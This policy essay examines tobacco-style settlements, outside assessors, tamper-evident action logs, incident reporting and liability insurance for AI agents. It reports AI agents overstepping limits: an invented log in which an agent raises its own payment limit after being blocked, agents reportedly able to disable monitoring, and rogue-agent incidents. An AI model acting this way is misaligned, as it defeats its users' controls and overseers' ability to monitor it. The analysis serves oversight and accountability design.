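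### Why the courts upheld the escrow laws

Two cigarette importers that had not joined the agreement sued New York in 2002. They argued that the state's escrow law forced them into a cartel and so conflicted with the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain trade. In 2004 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. It reasoned that the state might have given private companies control over prices if its law forced outsiders to join an agreement that punished companies for gaining customers.

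The importers could not prove this at trial, and they lost their appeal in 2010. Raggi's opinion relied on evidence that outsiders set their own prices, had gained market share and paid slightly less than companies that had joined late. The court compared the escrow law to a flat tax, which can lead companies to all raise prices without any agreement. Federal antitrust law also generally does not apply to a state's own policies.

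The court did not decide whether the settlement itself was legal, because the importers could not challenge it. A company usually gains when its competitors charge more. In 2001 another federal appeals court had treated the agreement as an illegal limit on output, but ruled that the cigarette makers were immune because the law protects dealings with the government. Five other appeals courts rejected challenges to similar escrow laws. A state that set the payments itself could therefore probably impose much the same burden on AI companies that refused to join a settlement.

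The best defence of the escrow laws is that smoking takes decades to kill. Without a deposit, a company outside the settlement could sell cheap cigarettes for ten years, pay the profits to its owners and have nothing left when the states sued. The model law that came with the agreement includes this argument, which is sound. Critics reply that the laws made outside companies pay for harm they had not caused. The Cato Institute pointed out that some had never been sued and others did not exist in 1998.

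That reply is only partly right, because the deposits were meant to cover future claims. The size of the deposits is harder to defend. The agreement calls for a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" of the companies that signed, so the deposits matched what those companies paid and depended little on the harm a company that hadn't signed was likely to cause. Viscusi and Hersch observed that even a completely safe cigarette would have carried the same charge.

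### Could an AI settlement copy the design?

No attorney general has proposed a settlement like the tobacco one for AI, and most of the states' current suits over rogue agents and chatbots are against OpenAI alone. A charge on OpenAI's sales would mainly help its competitors. A settlement modeled on the tobacco one could raise prices across the market only if nearly all the frontier labs signed it.

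AI labs might profit from a settlement like the tobacco one. Klemperer and Bulow (1998) warned in *The Tobacco Deal* that the state settlements could open the way to collusion throughout the economy, and the following example is adapted from one about coal in a speech by Bulow. Suppose every frontier lab agreed to pay the states 10 cents for each hour an agent works beyond 80 per cent of the lab's 2026 hours. A lab that sold 100 million hours in 2026, and the same number the next year, would owe $2 million. But each extra hour would cost every lab 10 cents more to sell, so prices might rise by about 10 cents. The lab would then collect another $10 million and be $8 million better off than before the settlement.

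The comparison with tobacco depends on customers having nowhere else to go. Smokers are addicted and often loyal to a brand, while a business can move its agents to another model if the price rises. Open-weight models make switching easier. Cigarettes have to enter the country physically, and New York could seize packs without a tax stamp, yet some companies outside the settlement still avoided the system by selling online or on Indian reservations. Open-weight models need no stamp, and when a business runs one on its own computers, there may be no sale for a state to count.

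States could charge the cloud companies that run open-weight models, or the businesses that deploy them. This would cover large users but probably miss many small ones. The frontier labs would then have a reason to ask for restrictions on the models themselves, which would protect the labs' market shares more than any escrow law would.

AI companies' market shares also change too quickly for the tobacco formula. Cigarette brands last for decades, so sales from 1997 were still a reasonable baseline in 2007. An AI lab that led the market in 2026 could be far behind two years later and still hold an exemption based on its old sales, while a newcomer with a better model would have to pay from its first sale.

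The amount of the deposit would also be largely a guess. States could estimate the medical costs of smoking from decades of data, but nobody knows how much damage an hour of an agent's work will cause on average. Escrow could still help, since a start-up might go bankrupt before paying for a serious incident. But holding its money for 25 years would make little sense when most victims would discover the damage within months.

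### Terms that should worry a judge

A charge on future use that all the leading labs pay would be the clearest warning sign. A sum based on each lab's past revenue could raise the same amount without making each new sale more expensive. Exemptions based on past market share would also be suspect, even if the labs presented them as help for small companies.

A discount for labs that lose customers to outsiders would be worse, because it could leave those labs little reason to cut their prices. Bulow calculated that R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson might earn more when a smoker bought a pack from a company outside the settlement than when the smoker bought one of theirs.

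States can also become too dependent on the companies they are supposed to police. Many states sold bonds backed by future tobacco payments. In 2003, after Philip Morris lost a $10 billion case in Illinois and faced a $12 billion appeal bond, the tobacco bonds lost 20 per cent of their value and California cancelled a sale, according to Viscusi and Hersch. The states now stood to lose money if smokers won large verdicts. A state that relied on yearly payments from OpenAI might hesitate to sue it over another breach.

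Requiring companies outside the settlement to set money aside would not necessarily be anticompetitive. The requirement would be easier to justify if a start-up could reduce its deposit by showing that its agents were safe, and could get the money back within a few years. It would be much harder to justify if the settling labs had helped set the amount, or if states that refused to pass the law would lose settlement money.

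Officials could check for these problems before a settlement took effect. The FTC staff report *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1997), requested by three members of Congress, examined how an earlier tobacco proposal would affect prices and profits. The FTC could do the same for a multistate AI settlement, and its investigation may already be giving it some of the documents it would need.

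## Outside assessors, action logs and incident reports

AI companies have already accepted some of the duties that an order or settlement might impose. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors into their offices, and six large companies have promised independent audits. These arrangements are only months old, but they give some idea of what such duties would cost and which companies could bear them.

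### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should oversee these controls and make sure the company fixes any problems.

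The accord creates no legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". But Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments. Cautious customers may choose a lab's agents because it says an outsider checks its controls, and if no outsider does, that claim is deceptive under Section 5. The FTC has long used the same reasoning against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

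The accord alone would be weak evidence for such a case, because a lab could reply that it signed a statement of good intentions for the president and that no customer relied on it. Later statements are riskier for the labs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has presented its agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The FTC could test that claim by asking what the assessors could see.

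This legal risk falls on the companies that signed, not on start-ups that made no promises. In the longer run, the accord could still favour the signatories, because they also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text mentions that laws may follow. Six large companies could then draft the rules for their smaller competitors. Ferguson seems aware of this possibility. At the Reuters event in September, he warned against listening only to existing companies about how they would like the government to regulate them.

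### Anthropic's assessors from METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It gave the team's six members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). When Amodei proposed the idea in September, he compared it to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

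The argument for such access is that a lab cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic proposed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outsiders see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It said that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

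The first report under this kind of access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It was about the speed of Anthropic's research and had little to do with rogue agents, but it showed how redaction works in practice. METR could publish its main conclusions, while Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

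That is a fair commercial reason, but readers cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR. The assessor's reputation therefore matters more than it would if the evidence were public. A lab that can attract a well-known assessor gains an advantage that a start-up with an unknown one cannot easily match.

Some critics do not think METR deserves trust as an outside assessor. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

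METR has shown more independence than this suggests, criticising Anthropic despite their close ties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds and expected Anthropic to revise its report. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic made the commitment itself. An FTC order could make regular outside assessments compulsory, as the GoDaddy order did.

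### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
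- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

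OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, although Transluce may tell readers if these affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

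Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. This restriction would have mattered in July, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem under the current terms, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it in the full report, but customers and competitors would not.

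Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are sensible, but OpenAI still controls much of the evidence. An FTC order would probably go further, since GoDaddy's order does not let the company use trade secrecy to keep its assessor's documents from the agency.

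### Who can get an assessor?

Outside assessors have started with the largest labs. METR's pilot study of agents inside AI companies, which began in February 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR now works with both of the labs that the FTC has named. This makes sense for safety because those labs have the most capable models. But a start-up that needs an outside assessment to win a cautious customer may have to wait for one.

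Price is hard to judge because some of the best-known assessors do not charge. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which supplied free use of its models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. The amount of labour gives a rough idea of what the work might cost. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to

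2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of work,

or about half a person-year. Apollo Research's six people would contribute two person-years over four months if they worked full-time. Suppose a person-year costs $400,000, an invented figure. The METR assessment would then cost about $210,000 and the Apollo assessment $800,000. Even the larger sum is only 0.004 per cent of yearly revenue for a lab with $20 billion. It is 0.8 per cent for a start-up with $100 million and 16 per cent for one with $5 million.

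On these assumptions, a mid-sized start-up could afford an assessment but might not find anyone to do it. A pool of 100 qualified people, again an invented number, could complete about 190 assessments a year on the scale of METR's, or 50 on the scale of Apollo's. If the FTC required several frontier labs to hire assessors at once, those labs could take up most of that capacity. Free assessment makes the shortage worse in one respect, because a start-up cannot secure a nonprofit's time by offering more money than OpenAI if the nonprofit doesn't charge.

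A large lab could also buy an assessor. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Such a purchase would take a supplier away from every other lab. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but an acquisition would create a much bigger conflict.

METR is reportedly part of the FTC investigation, which adds to the uncertainty even if the agency only wants information from it. If the investigation damaged METR's reputation, OpenAI and Anthropic would both lose an assessor and would probably compete with smaller companies for a replacement. Financial auditing had a similar loss in 2002, when Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed after its conviction in the Enron scandal and its clients had to choose among the remaining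 four. Nothing public suggests that METR has done anything comparable.

A shared standard could help small companies. If every assessor ran the same tests and reported results the same way, a customer could compare a start-up's agent with OpenAI's without having heard of either assessor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted for this, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and the assessor tries to verify or disprove them. A start-up could, for example, claim only that its agent cannot send a payment without a person's approval, and a competent security firm could test that in days.

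The existing standards do not go this far. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe the conditions it worked under. Readers can use that description to judge how much freedom the assessor had, but not how safe the agent is. Experience in auditing also suggests that a good standard may not be enough. Many accounting firms apply the same rules, yet four audit nearly all of the largest American companies, partly because investors recognise their names.

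Open-weight models have an advantage here because outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. A start-up that builds an agent on such a model could rely on published tests and pay only for an assessment of its own controls. A start-up that builds on a closed model depends on the frontier lab to share the assessor's findings, and that lab may sell a competing agent.

### What an agent's log records

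A log costs less than an assessor and is more useful after something has gone wrong. "Audit trails tell the real story", Ferguson said at the Reuters event. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this amounts to a de facto federal standard that requires companies to keep unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That reading goes further than Ferguson, who also rejected detailed European-style rules. Such a standard is also untested. In August, *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) counted at least 13 FTC cases since September 2024, all about how companies marketed AI.

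In this invented example, a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its bills.

| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this week's invoices |
| 9:00 | The agent may read invoices and make payments of up to $5,000 each |
| 9:04 | The agent pays an invoice for $3,200 |
| 9:06 | The agent tries to pay an invoice for $8,000, and the software blocks it |
| 9:07 | The agent opens the settings and raises the limit to $10,000 |
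| 9:08 | The agent pays the invoice for $8,000 |

If the $8,000 invoice turns out to be fraudulent, the entry at 9:07 is the most important one. Without it, the developer could argue that the wholesaler had approved payments of up to $10,000. The wholesaler can use the entry to prove that the agent overrode its instructions, but the developer can still point out that the wholesaler gave the agent an account that could change the limit. A court could use the log to divide the loss between them, but not to learn why the agent raised the limit. The agent's written reasoning may help explain that, although it does not always accurately describe what led to the action.

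A log is good evidence only if nobody has altered it. One common safeguard is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that changes if anyone edits the text. The computer calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its code and H is the method of calculation. If someone later deletes the entry at 9:07, every code after it stops matching. The company can send the latest code to an outsider each day, so that it cannot quietly recalculate the whole chain. This protects entries already in the log, but it cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it, especially as OpenAI has reported that its own agents could disable monitoring.

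Federal courts accept records that a machine produces automatically if a qualified person certifies how the system works. A company may still hesitate to keep detailed logs because the FTC or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them, but without logs it cannot easily prove that it took precautions. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that future disputes may depend partly on the steps a developer has documented. It also advises developers to build in logs because online platforms may otherwise refuse to admit their agents.

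Storing action logs costs very little. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each took 1,000 actions a day, and each log entry took up 10 kilobytes, it would collect about 3,650 gigabytes a year. At a typical cloud price of around 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of entries would cost less than $900 a year. Saving everything the agents read could take a hundred times as much space, but would still cost less than $90,000 a year.

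Human review is much more expensive. If software flagged one action in a thousand and a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the company would need about ten reviewers to cover 83 hours of work a day. A start-up with ten agents would need only 50 minutes a day. Both costs grow with the number of actions, so a logging duty should affect concentration less than a duty to hire assessors. Designing the system is a fixed cost, but a small deployer could buy one ready-made.

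Detailed logs are also worth stealing because they contain customers' emails, invoices and passwords. A lab can learn from its logs which tasks its agents fail at, and a lab with many customers could use that information to improve its models faster than a newcomer could. An order could reduce this advantage by limiting the lab's use of the logs to security and legal claims.

For open-weight models, the duty to keep logs would have to fall on the deployer, because a developer such as Z.ai has no record of what its model does on somebody else's computer. A business that switched to a free model to avoid a frontier lab's logging would still have to keep its own logs.

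### Reporting incidents to the government

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in early October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

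The Force's leaders, who include Ferguson, warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October. The group has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build the system through which labs report breaches, hacks and other problems.

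A company would probably not break any law by staying silent. The Force's powers were unclear when Trump created it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026), and a task force generally cannot impose penalties unless Congress has authorised them. The instruction may still have some influence on companies because Ferguson also runs the FTC. If a lab hid an incident while advertising its agents as safe, the FTC could use the silence as evidence of deception.

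Even a small company could afford to file an incident report, but detecting incidents is expensive. A duty to report only the incidents a company happens to discover would reward poor monitoring, but requiring companies to search their records as well would burden small labs more than large ones.

A useful rule would also have to define an incident, or a start-up with three engineers could spend much of its time reporting harmless errors. To reduce the burden on small companies, the rule could require an immediate report only when an agent entered someone else's system or caused damage, and a yearly summary of other incidents.

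Competitors could benefit if the government shared what it learned. A start-up could fix a weakness that OpenAI had spent heavily to find. But if only the labs that filed reports received warnings, the largest labs would learn the most, because they run the most agents and would have the most incidents to report.

### Registration under the AI AGENT Act

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a public register of approved agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act in June, before the Hugging Face breach. Much of the draft is about competition.

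The draft would have the FTC set safety and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet companies that provide agents, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026). Every agent would have to be linked to the identity of the person operating it, and users could grant or withdraw its permissions. CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* that agents would have to act in their users' best interests, much as financial advisers and lawyers must for their clients.

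The draft is not law. According to Nair, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported on 6 July that no federal guidance dealt specifically with AI agents. The White House accord and the Force's instruction came later, but neither is a detailed rule. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed a separate bill in September that would create security standards for agents.

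Warner's register would address the advantage of famous names more directly than any private standard. A start-up on the FTC's list would have the same official approval as OpenAI, without needing METR to vouch for it. The cost of vetting would still be harder for small companies to bear, and the shortage of assessors could delay them. If established labs were vetted first, the register might keep newcomers out for months. The FTC could limit this by giving small providers temporary approval for low-risk tasks, such as comparing prices, while they waited.

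The draft's effect on market power may depend even more on its access rule. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one agent provider that meets the FTC's standards. If each user could pick any provider on the register, a start-up could reach the customers of a huge shopping site even if the site preferred to keep outside agents away. If the platform could comply by admitting one provider of its own choice, it would probably pick a large partner, and registration would do little for other providers.

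## Insurance for harm done by AI agents

Liability insurance pays for harm that a company causes to others, up to a limit, in exchange for a premium. A start-up with little money can use a policy to make its promise of compensation believable, if an insurer will sell it one. Insurers have to judge how risky an agent is, and they lose money if they judge badly.

### How insurers price a risk

A premium starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. In the earlier example, each business using an agent had a 1 per cent chance per year of an incident that costs outsiders $2 million, so the expected loss was $20,000 a year. The insurer adds its running costs, say $6,000 per customer, and a margin for uncertainty, because the number of claims varies from year to year and it must hold enough capital to pay them.

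Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 of these businesses and their incidents are unrelated. It can expect ten claims a year, costing $20 million in total, and would receive more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. An extra $20 million of capital would therefore be enough to pay its claims in almost any year. If investors want a 10 per cent return on that capital, the margin is $2,000 per customer and the premium is $28,000.

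Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that causes an incident at all of them. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer will usually owe nothing and occasionally owe $2 billion. To be sure it can pay, it needs about $1.98 billion of extra capital.

| Yearly amount per customer | Unrelated incidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
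| Running costs | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Return on capital | $2,000 | $198,000 |
| Premium | $28,000 | $224,000 |

Few businesses would pay $224,000 to insure against an expected loss of $20,000. Most real cases lie between the two columns, but even a weak connection between customers matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the insurer's total yearly loss from *n* customers is

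σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]),

where σ is the standard deviation for one customer, about $199,000 here. With 1,000 unrelated customers, the result is $6.3 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to $20.9 million. Signing up more customers normally makes an insurer's losses more predictable, but it cannot remove the part of the risk that they share.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty security update crashed computers around the world. An insurer can protect itself by limiting how much it pays for any one fault or how many customers using the same model it covers. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends mapping which customers depend on which model and setting a separate overall limit for AI losses. In theory, such measures could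 favour smaller labs, because a customer using a less popular model adds less to the insurer's largest possible loss.

Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of an incident. They often do not know which models their customers use or what those models may do. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, businesses with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy, and may become less careful once insured. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable.

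### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Older policies do not mention AI, so by default they may cover these harms when AI causes them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they never charged for it.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The first removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation-type claims. The second removes cover only for defamation-type claims. The third removes injury and damage from the separate cover for a company's products and finished work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained model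 that can write text or code, and therefore most agents.

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big I, a trade association for insurance agents, puts approvals at just over 41 per cent and rejections below 1 per cent. Pending requests may explain the difference, but on either count regulators rarely refuse.

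An insurer that has permission to use the exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That is few for a country with millions of businesses, though more could be added as policies come up for renewal.

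W.R. Berkley, another insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A business could therefore lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

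Though numerous, these exclusions matter less for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, because insurers removed most data losses from general liability policies years ago, when they began to sell separate cyber insurance. A company whose agent enters another company's network would usually claim on its cyber policy or its cover for faulty technology services.

### Cyber insurance after the July breach

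Cyber insurers were revising their policies by late August, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most were clarifying how existing terms apply to agents, and few were adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it.

Coverage is less clear when an agent misuses access that its owner gave it. A company might let an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose customers' data. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) points out that such an incident may not begin with unauthorised access. The loss could then fall outside the policy's definition of a security failure. The definition of a "user" can cause the same problem if it includes only employees and contractors.

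Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses caused by a single model that harms many customers at once, and by an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. The first exclusion would leave businesses uninsured against the losses that are hardest for the private market to absorb.

The breach probably sped up this work but did not start it. Verisk had confirmed on 10 July, before the breach became public, that it was considering exclusions for agents. Insurers also had little evidence of actual losses. The cyber insurer Resilience attributed none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to the misuse of AI agents and 85.3 per cent to people who believed a fraudulent message or request, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). Those figures cover only one insurer and end before the breach.

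New cover also appeared after July. In October, the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The next month, Cowbell began selling small and medium-sized businesses a separate policy for AI agents, according to Rosanes' *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (2026).

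### Policies that require tests

Specialist AI policies have coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers limits of up to $50 million, but insures agents only if they meet its own standard, AIUC-1.

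The standard has 51 requirements, including isolated test environments, protection of passwords and human oversight. Every three months, outsiders must try to make the agent fail. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported that Lovable, whose agents build software for people who mostly cannot program, was the first coding platform to pass. Its customers have cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market.

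AIUC profits if businesses believe they need special AI insurance, which is a reason for caution about its research. In July it published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents sat in silent cover, and described a scenario with $100 billion in direct losses. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, and argued in May that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber insurance.

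Anthropic has a further connection to AIUC because its cofounder Ben Mann was an early investor, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). A start-up that wants AIUC's cover may therefore have to meet a standard from a company with ties to one of the start-up's rivals. Those ties don't show that the standard is unfair, and insurers at Lloyd's have a financial reason to want requirements that reduce claims.

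### The company that cannot pay

A start-up with $5 million in assets might run agents that have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $5 million, so it expects to pay $50,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $300,000 a year would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, but it would save the start-up only $25,000. The start-up would skip it, and could then charge less than a rival that paid for it.

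The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance is one solution. If the start-up had to insure the whole $100 million, the safeguard would cut the expected-loss part of its premium from $1 million to $500,000 and would be worth buying.

This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and the start-up no longer risks even its own $5 million. Compulsory insurance could then make the start-up less careful.

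The law professor Gabriel Weil and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio have both called for compulsory insurance for AI developers. Their argument is sound where an agent could plausibly cause great harm, because victims would otherwise bear the losses when a company cannot pay. But the law must not require more cover than insurers sell. If it required $500 million of cover while specialist policies offered at most $50 million, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could comply.

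A better rule would tie the amount of cover to what the agent can do. Zhu argues that an insurer should care most about how much authority an agent has, since the same model is less risky when it drafts emails than when it makes payments or runs machinery. Under this rule, a start-up could enter the market with a limited agent and buy more cover as it gave the agent more authority.

### The Price-Anderson Act

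Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. A serious reactor accident could bankrupt a utility, and private insurers would not cover enough of the possible harm. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065.

The Act now relies on two layers of private money. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of insurance, the amount in force since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total available is

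$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

The nuclear industry's liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation after a larger accident, but victims aren't guaranteed any payment from the Treasury. The original Act relied much more on the government, which promised up to $500 million per accident.

The industry pool has never had to pay. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of coverage. The Act shows that insurers will cover a dangerous industry if the law limits their share of the loss, but it is still unknown whether reactor owners would promptly pay billions for another owner's accident.

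Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the worst harm it might cause. If an accident cost $100 billion, $83.7 billion would fall outside the cap. The subsidy would be worth about $84,000 a year to each reactor if the chance of such an accident were one in a million per reactor per year, and about $8.4 million if it were one in 10,000.

Published estimates of the subsidy also vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The Act's defenders reply that no utility could pay $100 billion, and that victims can collect more from the pool than from a bankrupt company. That is a good argument for the pool, but it does not justify capping the liability of companies that could afford to pay more.

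### A similar pool for AI labs

The AIUC report sketches an AI version of nuclear insurance, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, according to CSIS. CSIS supports a layered design with federal money above the private layers. But it warns that a law would have to define which AI failures count as one event, because businesses use a popular model in millions of places, whereas regulators know where every reactor is.

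The effect on competition would depend on how the pool divided its costs. Suppose five labs with combined yearly revenue of $100 billion owed $20 billion after an accident. A lab with $5 billion in revenue would owe $4 billion if the five paid equal amounts, but $1 billion if they paid in proportion to revenue. A developer that gives away an open-weight model might owe nothing under the proportional formula, even if its model caused the accident.

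A liability cap would also be worth most to the labs whose agents could do the most damage. If only pool members had the cap, a newcomer outside the pool would face unlimited claims and might struggle to raise money. Members would have reason to inspect one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents, but they could also use safety as an excuse to keep a rival out.

Congress would favour frontier labs if it copied another part of the nuclear system, in which a plant operator's insurance also protects the companies that designed and supplied the reactor. If deployers had to buy similar cover for agents, they would be paying for insurance that protects OpenAI and Anthropic from many claims.

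### Which AI companies would benefit?

Large labs can pay for much of their own risk. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, six times the highest limit in the specialist market. OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, a payment few start-ups could survive.

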